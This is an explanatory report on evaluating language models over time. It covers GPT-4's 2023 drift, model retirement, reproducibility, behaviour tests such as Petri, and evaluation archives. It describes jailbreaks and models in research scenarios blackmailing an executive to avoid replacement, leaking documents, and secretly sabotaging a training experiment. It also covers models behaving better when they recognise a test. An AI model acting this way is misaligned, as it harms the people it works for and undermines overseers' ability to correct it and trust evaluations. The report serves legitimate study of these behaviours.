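OpenAI offered a dated snapshot of each model for each month. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation and left the system prompt, the instructions that a service places before the user's message, at its default. These are the main results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
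| Count the "happy" numbers in a range | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Code ran as written and passed | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
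| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10 and then to 1. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Results on an eighth kind of task, visual puzzles, hardly changed.

GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction. Between March and June, its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions.

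Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. Most of the difference between the two months was therefore not random.

Average scores did not show all of the changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 4% of the questions could have gone from wrong to right, and between about 4% and 8% went from right to wrong. A hospital that had checked the March version's answers on particular topics would have had to repeat those checks.

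GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so these percentages don't indicate how current models perform. OpenAI no longer offers either of the GPT-3.5 versions in the study.

### A test that contained only primes

The study's first version found a larger drop. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that called every number prime would score 100%, and one that called every number composite would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from composites.

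Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers and found the reverse pattern. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". They concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and that only their usual answer had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. The March score looks like evidence of real ability, but the new composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model could call these composite, call everything else prime, and score:

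½ × 100% + ½ × 67% ≈ 84%

This matches the March version's score, though that doesn't prove the model used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. But the model also wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although it is, and for 19,997 it listed the primes to try without showing the divisions. A fairer test would mix primes with composites that have no small factors.

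One undisputed change is that the June version of GPT-4 did not follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. The instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point was that a model's capability is different from its behaviour. Capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They explain that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper. An update can therefore change how a model answers without removing any of its capabilities.

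This distinction was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since used later stages of training to teach models to reason at length, which has raised their scores on hard tests. But the distinction still explains several of the 2023 results.

In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 put three backquotes before and after its code, a common way to display code in a chat window. The code can't run with those marks in place, so the score fell from 52% to 10%. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the score rose instead, from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that 18-point rise has an unpaired margin of error of about 19 points, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, though there was no sign that it had become worse.

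In the Wikipedia test, by contrast, better formatting may explain part of GPT-4's apparent improvement between March and June. In March, it sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer.

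Which score matters depends on what it is used for. A company whose software runs GPT-4's code automatically would care about the fall to 10%, because its product would stop working. A researcher who wants to know whether models are getting better at programming should use the 70% score. To track both over time, evaluators can keep one prompt and scoring rule fixed, and separately report the best result they can get from each model. Even that best result may miss some capabilities, for instance if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

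### What can change beneath a model's name

Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing different versions because the snapshots had different dates, but someone who uses a model under an undated product name may not know that it has changed. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT month by month and found that its score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Its score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September. The researchers suspected that the model had been updated, partly because several scores changed in the same months.

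Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, so the conclusion from a single test could easily have depended on when it was run.

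Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe a hosted product as a system with many parts, of which the language model is only one. Developers can change most of these parts without changing the name:

| Part of the service | Example of a change | With a dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the model's learned numbers | More fine-tuning | Should stay fixed |
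| Routing | A different model answers some questions | Should stay fixed, but outsiders can't check |
| System prompt | New hidden instructions about tone | May still change |
| Safety filters | The service blocks replies it used to allow | May still change |
| Serving software and hardware | The developer stores the weights less precisely to save money | May still change |
| Default settings | A different temperature | Fixed only if the tester sets them |

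Using the snapshot's full name is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee the same test conditions. Names containing "latest" are even less reliable, because the developer can point them to a new model without notice.

OpenAI describes a pinned model, which the user selects by its exact version, as stable and says it won't make changes that affect the outputs. This promise covers more than the weights. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the promise but notes that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps it. Outsiders could run the same questions on a pinned model every month and compare any changes with the model's ordinary variation. A large change would be good evidence that OpenAI had altered something, but it wouldn't show which part of the service was responsible.

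### How quickly models disappear

A snapshot also has to remain available. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly asked models to list the rules and conditions in the same prompt and checked whether the lists agreed. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026 on one company's hosting service. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main results.

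One company withdrew the ten models in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July, and two decisions by one company are a poor basis for estimating a general rate of withdrawal. The models were open, so other hosts or people with downloaded copies may still be able to run them, but Sarkar could no longer repeat the study as designed.

The withdrawals had two consequences. An early version of the study concluded that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the testing software timed out after 60 seconds, which may be too short for a model that reasons at length before it answers. Because the host had withdrawn the models, Sarkar could not confirm this explanation and retracted the claim. A second experiment used eleven models that were still available, but only four of them had been in the first. Those four ranked similarly in both experiments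 (rank correlation 0.80), but four models are too few to establish that the order holds.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured the problem across biomedical research in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They used a GPT-4o snapshot to search 61,077 biomedical abstracts from 2022 to early 2026, and found 8,506 in which researchers had used a specific language model. They then dropped names too vague to identify a model, such as "ChatGPT", and kept the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

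In 41.6% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model, or planned to, by two years after the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the developer had retired it before publication. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement. GPT-4 lasted much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's schedule listed its retirement date as 23 October, more than three years after its release.

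Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to repeat any of the studies, so these figures measure only a risk. The problem could be larger, since they left out the papers with the vaguest model names and assumed that open-weight models are never withdrawn. It could also be smaller, because some of the findings probably hold for newer models.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published work. They took 78 language-model studies from a leading 2024 software engineering conference and seven from another conference, chosen because they had a badge for sharing their code or data.

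| Stage | Studies left |
|---|---|
| Language-model studies | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's services | 69 |
| Seemed to provide usable code and data | 18 |
| Complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Missing code and data were a bigger obstacle than withdrawn models. Most of the 85 studies had shared neither, or had shared too little to be useful. Among the 18 that looked promising, the most common problems were missing files and incompatible software, while withdrawn models affected at least four. The original researchers could still upload a missing file or repair their code, but they can't restore a model that OpenAI has withdrawn.

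Angermeir and colleagues repeated the experiments from the five studies that ran, up to 30 times each, within a budget of $500 per study. One study had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The original study had not recorded the exact version of GPT-4, and Angermeir and colleagues had to rebuild part of its software, so a change in the model is only one possible cause of the lower result.

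Another study proposed adding information about a program's structure to the prompt when asking a model to summarise code. Most of its experiments used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the part that used GPT-3.5, probably with a newer version. The added information still helped slightly with Java, but now made results worse for Python and PHP. In this case, the conclusion about which method was better changed as well as the scores.

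### The case for open weights

Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should use open-weight models wherever possible. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and run a known version, without the hidden prompts and filters of a commercial product. If the developer takes the model down, people who saved a copy can still use it.

Open weights also allow tests that hosted models usually don't. Suppose a passage describes a camper who has forgotten her pillow, and stops just before naming what she fills an old sweater with instead. A researcher can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the next word, even if it would have written neither. Most hosted services return only the text the model generated, perhaps with a few of the most likely alternatives.

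Michaelov and colleagues accept that hosted models are suitable for some research. If a model proves a theorem and people can check the proof, the result stands even if the developer later withdraws the model. Researchers who study how a popular chatbot affects its users have to use that chatbot. But Michaelov and colleagues consider hosted models generally unsuitable for measuring performance or comparing models, unless the developer guarantees a stable version.

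The main difficulty is that the most capable models are often available only through their developers. Michaelov and colleagues reply that readers shouldn't accept claims about those models' performance without evidence that the tests were reliable. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a model for a study, but people who want to know what the best current systems can do have to test them, even if nobody can repeat the test later.

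Even with open weights, results can vary with the software and hardware, and contamination is hard to check if the developer keeps the training data private. The largest model in Sarkar's study has 675 billion parameters, so many research groups would have to pay a host to run it, and the host may withdraw it.

### Findings that hold across several models

Another response is to rely less on any particular model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, distinguish replicability (getting the reported results again with the same data and model) from robustness (getting similar findings with the same data but different models). A conclusion that several models support can still stand if one of them is withdrawn.

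They also propose a less strict standard for replication. Researchers would run a model several times and report the average and the spread. A replication would succeed if its results fell within a margin chosen in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. They point out that human coders also disagree with one another and may label the same text differently a year later.

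This approach works well for general claims, such as that a certain way of writing prompts improves accuracy. It can't establish whether GPT-4 got worse between March and June 2023, because results from Llama or Gemma don't show how GPT-4 changed.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had language models label politicians' tweets as civil or uncivil, then compared the mistakes. For each pair of model set-ups, they divided the number of tweets that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52, whereas unrelated errors would have given about 0.13. All five set-ups mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that they had trained on labelled examples, got 182 of those right. Agreement among five models may therefore be much weaker evidence that a label is correct than it would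 be if their errors were unrelated.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera still prefer open-weight models, partly because researchers can save the exact version. A group can combine the two approaches by storing several open models from different developers and using them to repeat old results and check new ones.

### Keeping old results useful

The easiest remedy is to save every response. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording the interactions and the exact model version and settings. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could use them to correct several analyses after the models were no longer available. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and responses, which made it easier for Narayanan and Kapoor to find the flaw in the test.

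Later researchers can rescore saved responses, but they can't get answers to new questions from them. If someone wrote a fairer prime-number test today, GPT-3.5's saved responses would not show how the model would have scored.

A second remedy is to run the same stored model in every study. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline. If researchers keep its weights and settings fixed, they can also use it to check whether the test itself has changed. Suppose a hosted model scores 80% in March and 74% in September, while the stored model scores 60% both times. If the fall is too large to be chance, a change in the hosted service probably caused it. If the stored model also falls 6 points, the researchers should first look for a change in their own questions or software.

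This costs money every time, and researchers have to replace the stored model once the tests become too hard for it. Changes in the software may also affect the two models differently, so researchers can't simply subtract one model's loss from the other's.

Developers could do the most to help, because only they can run their withdrawn models. Michaelov and colleagues ask them to let users choose an exact version, to keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and to give researchers good reason to trust that they will do both. In 2026 they knew of no developer that did all of this. OpenAI's promise of stable pinned models covers part of the first request, but OpenAI can still retire those models.

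A promise to preserve a retired model's weights would help, but researchers would also need access to the model, and the developer would have to preserve the serving software and default settings. Reopening old models occasionally, for example when a major benchmark publishes a new edition, might be cheaper than running them all the time. Evaluators could then give the same new questions to models released several years apart.

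Without such access, a published retirement date at least gives evaluators time to run the old model on the newest tests and save its responses to every item. They can then compare later models with it on the same items until those items leak or become too easy.

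## Behaviour tests: the same scenarios given to successive models

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's behaviour changed more clearly than its capabilities did. Many evaluators now study behaviour directly by putting a model in a situation and recording whether it tends to, for example, flatter the user, lie or help with a crime. Evaluators can give the same situations to each new release to check whether models are becoming safer, but the rate of bad behaviour can fall for several reasons, only some of which mean that the new model is safer.

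Many behaviour tests, unlike arithmetic questions, have no agreed right answer. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an automated testing tool, describes models that worked for fictional companies and came across signs of wrongdoing. Some tried to report the company, occasionally for something as harmless as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic thinks current models generally shouldn't do this, because they often misunderstand what they see. Another evaluator might count some of the reports as good conduct and score the same responses differently.

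Developers train their models to avoid bad results in behaviour tests. Training on mathematics usually makes a model better at mathematics, but training it to behave well in one kind of test may teach it little about other situations. A good result is also weaker evidence in a behaviour test than in a test of ability. Solving many new, hard problems requires some ability to solve them, but a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere.

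### Questions written by a language model

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) reduced the work of creating behaviour tests by having a language model write them. For one type of test, the model wrote statements that a person with some trait, such as a desire for power, would agree or disagree with. The researchers then filtered the statements using a second model's estimates of whether each one fitted its label. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The project produced 154 datasets.

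Its best-known finding was that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers put a short biography before a question, describing the user as, say, a conservative or a liberal. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, the largest models' answers matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

Anyone can run these fixed datasets on later models. The finding did not hold for every model, however. In 2023 a blogger known as nostalgebraist ran one of the sycophancy sets on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Later users also criticised the items. Many statements in a set are close paraphrases of one another, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions. A model's agreement with a statement about power is also weak evidence of what it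 would do with power, and the crowdworkers' checks did not resolve this problem. The datasets are now mostly of historical interest, since developers can easily train a chatbot to reply that it doesn't want power.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, tested actions instead of opinions. The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. From the emails, it learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to have Alex replaced later that day. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company is abandoning. The researchers never told the model to blackmail anyone, but they removed the honest alternatives, for example by making the chief executive unreachable, so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the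 replacement.

They ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified the responses, with help from simple text matching. The last column of the table comes from a separate scenario, in which a rival company asks for secret documents and the model faces no threat of replacement:

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goals only |
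|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and only one response leaked documents, which is good evidence that these pressures caused the behaviour. But no single number describes a model's tendency to misbehave. For example, GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle over replacement alone, but it leaked documents in 99 of 100 runs.

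Small changes in wording also matter. Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 12% after a short addition to the prompt. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and they did not search for prompts that worked especially well on other companies' models. This complicates comparisons with later Claude models too, because a successor with the same general tendency but slightly different triggers would probably score lower on prompts tuned to Opus 4.

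### Results on newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never blackmail anyone in the test. An independent re-run, *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), tested 22 models with a version of Anthropic's released code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs, even when the prompt stated that no human would review their actions.

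The re-run used GPT-4o as its classifier, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the original series. GPT-4.1 scored 91%, compared with 80% in Anthropic's tests. With 100 runs each, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so a difference in the software, the classifier or the hosted model probably changed the result. The 11-point gap is still much smaller than the fall from 96% for Opus 4 to zero for its successors, although a score of 0 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

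Some newer models still blackmail in this scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs, and four DeepSeek models, listed from older to newer, did so in 72%, 94%, 95% and 99%. The last two, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, had similar rates with the default prompt. Adding a safety instruction cut V4 Flash's rate to 10% but V4 Pro's only to 64%, a difference that testing with the default prompt alone would have missed.

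### Why the rate might have fallen

The newer models may have trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer report on Anthropic's work. They generated scenarios that closely resembled the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

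Training on near-copies of the test scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits. Among Anthropic's released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on these near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its blackmail score exaggerates how much its general behaviour had improved. This resembles contamination in coding tests, except that the model learned how to respond to a type of situation rather than a particular answer.

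Other training may have changed the models' disposition more generally. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model did better in the broader audits. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

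These results are better evidence of a real change because the training material looked so unlike the test. But they come mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company was assessing its own methods. The improvement also may not hold in every role a model plays, since Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. To study this, Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. It called 21.4% of the runs real and 64.8% a test, and gave no verdict in the rest. Even if it had blackmailed in every run without a verdict, its overall rate would have been:

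0.214 × 55.1% + 0.648 × 6.5% + 13.8% ≈ 30%

Without the extra instruction, Opus 4 had blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on the version. The instruction therefore changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure. The experiment also can't show that recognition caused the restraint, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, describes a more direct experiment. During training, internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content grew stronger on the misbehaviour tests. When researchers suppressed patterns related to recognising a test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some scenarios, but even in the worst case it did no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained only part of the improvement. This is the strongest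 evidence on the question for any one model, though the model may have had other ways of recognising the tests that the researchers did not suppress.

Anthropic's run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, whose results the company did not trust at release. According to a passage of the system card that Willison quotes, the company withheld full results on an expanded version of the scenarios because the model often said it was in a test. The scenarios were variations on three stories, and Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when it didn't say so. In the independent re-run, Sonnet 4.6 also identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs.

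### How often models recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests when asked. It used 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing.

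A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often a model mentioned, without being prompted, that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. They also found that models secretly misbehaved less often when they believed they were being tested.

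Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the observed rate is:

(1 − a) × 30% + a × 2%

A model that recognises 2% of the tests would show bad behaviour in about 29% of them. If a later model recognises 60%, the rate falls to about 13%, although it behaves exactly like the earlier model both when it recognises a test and when it doesn't. A developer could mistake this for a halving of bad behaviour.

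Evaluators could discard the runs in which a model mentions the test, but this only helps if it always mentions what it has noticed. Suppose the later model recognises 60% of the tests but mentions it in only half of those. Among the remaining runs, the rate of misbehaviour would be:

(0.40 × 30% + 0.30 × 2%)/0.70 = 18%

That is closer to 30% but still much too low.

Newer measurements vary widely by model and scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) introduced new scenarios, including one in which a model must run a training experiment it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. It suspected a test in 60% of runs, compared with 25% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10% or less for models from other companies.

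Here the model that most often suspected a test was also the worst behaved. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8, far too few runs to establish a difference. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that Claude models misbehave more when evaluators make them less aware of a test, while in some other models lower awareness goes with less concerning behaviour. A model that treats the scenario as a story may be playing its part. Evaluators therefore can't correct every model's score for test awareness in the same direction.

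Lynch and colleagues also warn against using their rates to rank models. They found this scenario by searching for failures, especially in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and might have found a version that made the other models fail more often if they had focused on those. A model that didn't misbehave in any of its 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of about 16%.

### Petri keeps the instructions and changes the conversation

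A published scenario becomes less useful as models learn about it. Anthropic designed Petri to generate a new conversation every time. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and supplies simulated documents and tools to the model being tested. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceived the user or tried to preserve itself.

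The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach, so evaluators must decide whether to count branches or whole conversations. If a model refuses twice and gives in on the third attempt, it has misbehaved in one of three branches under the first method, and the whole conversation counts as misbehaviour under the second.

The seeds and the scoring rubric stay the same, so evaluators can compare models tested in the same round with the same auditors and judges. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because many seeds give a model no reason to show a particular behaviour. If a model lied to the user in 5 of 111 conversations, its rate would be 4.5%. Adding 70 seeds that offer no reason to lie would lower that rate to 2.8%.

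Anthropic did add 70 seeds in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), and it revised the existing ones. The auditors and judges changed as well:

| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 111 | 181 |
| Auditors | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 |
| Judges | The same five models | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| Conversations per target | 555 | 362 |
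| Scores per target | 2,775 | 1,086 |

The two rounds have no auditor or judge in common, so a lower score in January doesn't show that a newer model behaves better. Comparisons within the January round are more reliable. In that round, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and recent models generally improved on their predecessors.

Changing the judge can change the results considerably. In the first round, o4-mini consistently rated transcripts as less misaligned than other judges, while GPT-5 was more lenient than the others towards three OpenAI models, including itself. *Measuring eval awareness* reports a similar problem with judges that compare two transcripts and pick the more realistic one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured test transcripts shown second, with a difference of 30 to 43 percentage points between positions, compared with 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5.

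Evaluators who have kept the old transcripts can repair this kind of break by having the new judge score them. Suppose an old model scored 0.30 with the old judge and its successor scores 0.20 with the new one. If the new judge gives the old transcripts 0.21, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the change of judge.

A new auditor causes a harder problem because it produces different conversations. Auditors also vary in reliability. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of its transcripts and made at least one badly formed tool call in about 30%. To measure the effect of a new auditor, evaluators have to run it on an old target, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn that model.

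Keeping the old auditor would not solve this, because its habits can reveal that a model is being tested. In a sample of conversations from the first version, auditors pretending to be users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did. Petri 2.0 has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages. Combined with the revised seeds, the filter reduced test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the revisions also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them, which can improve a model's score.

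Realistic wording has limited benefit. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that the structure of the story and its harmful premise revealed the test more than individual messages did. For Petri 3.0, Anthropic introduced an add-on that uses the target's real system prompt and surrounding software, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. The add-on should make the tests more realistic, but scores from the new setup will need to be compared separately with those from the old one.

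## Archives of evaluation results: Inspect Evals, Every Eval Ever and OpenEval

NIST could revisit old results from its search collections, and Sarkar could revisit those of withdrawn language models, because both had kept the systems' outputs. Most evaluators keep outputs in their own formats, if at all, and other groups seldom find them. EvaluatIR, the 2009 database of search results, was an early attempt to gather them in one place, but it was apparently little used.

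Newer projects have tried again to share tests and results, this time for language models. Inspect Evals maintains tests that anyone can run, Every Eval Ever collects scores with the settings used to produce them, and OpenEval collects individual test questions with the models' responses.

### Inspect Evals: keeping tests in working order

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched Inspect Evals in November 2024. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* names two partners, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. All the tests run on Inspect AI, the institute's own software for running evaluations, so a researcher can start any test with a short command instead of repairing its creators' code.

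Abbas and colleagues, who maintained the collection in 2025, looked for tests that other researchers cite, come from a major laboratory or academic group, and still distinguish between the best models. They preferred tasks that require a model to act rather than just answer questions. They also wanted published scores to check rebuilt tests against.

Volunteers do much of the rebuilding, in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one manager. Each volunteer writes a plan, which the manager and another volunteer review before coding starts. People also read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a human can complete the tasks. A broken tool can make a capable model look weak, and a model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

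The main check is to run a leading model and see whether its score falls within 5% of the published one. If a full run is too expensive, contributors use a random subset, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the items. Suppose the published score is 70%, the subset has 100 items, and the 5% margin means five percentage points. A perfectly rebuilt test would fail by chance about 27% of the time, while a test with a fault that lowered the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. With 500 items, the perfect test would fail only about 1.5% of the time, but the faulty one would still pass about half the time because its expected score is exactly at the edge of the margin. The check can therefore detect a badly broken scorer but not a small error.

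Scores often miss the limit because of unpublished settings, and someone then has to investigate. Tests of agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, may have few items, and a model may fail them all. The score then provides little information, so contributors have to look through the logs for faults they can fix.

The Inspect Evals collection grew from about 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 90 that September, according to Arcadia Impact's funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*. UK AISI's catalogue, also titled *Inspect Evals*, lists about 110 tests, including MMLU, SWE-bench, LiveBench and the blackmail scenario, in 12 categories. UK AISI's *Inspect AI* advertises over 200 ready-made evaluations for the harness, but that figure may include tests from outside the collection.

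Some tests stop working even with regular maintenance. According to the catalogue, the MATH dataset of 12,500 competition problems went offline after a copyright complaint from The Art of Problem Solving. An update to a Hugging Face software library stopped some tests from running. Arcadia Impact warns that such changes can also alter a test's behaviour without anyone noticing, which is worse for comparisons over time. Staff at UK AISI and its US counterpart reported that they did not fully trust the implementations and ran their own checks, duplicating work the collection should have saved them.

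By November 2026 the London non-profit Generality Labs had taken over the maintenance of Inspect Evals. According to its *Inspect Evals* (2026), the project now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report faults and upload logs that show them. People with a new test can list it in a register that links to their own code. This probably reduces reviewing work, but a link gives users less assurance than a maintained copy, since the owner may change or delete the code.

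Inspect Evals also has trouble getting results on private test sets, because each owner controls access differently. Abbas and colleagues suggested a trusted protocol for getting these results, along with a shared database of evaluation logs so that organisations would not keep paying to reproduce them.

### One record in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is such a database, although it also accepts scores from papers and leaderboards. Suppose a researcher uses Inspect to test OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 500 questions. A converter reads the log and fills in five blocks of metadata:

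| Block | What it records | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and how the result was obtained | The contributor's own run |
| Model | Which model, and how the tester reached it | GPT-4o mini, snapshot of 18 July 2024, through a hosted service |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, prompt and tools | Temperature 0, no tools |
| Results | Metric, score, uncertainty, and whether higher is better | Accuracy 72%, standard error 2 points |
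| Item-level data (optional) | Each prompt, response, reference answer and score | A linked file with 500 entries |

The researcher's log may give only the model's product name, so Batzner and colleagues' converter looks in the data returned with the responses for a more exact name, from which it can get the snapshot's date. The converter also stores the standard error with the accuracy rather than as a separate result.

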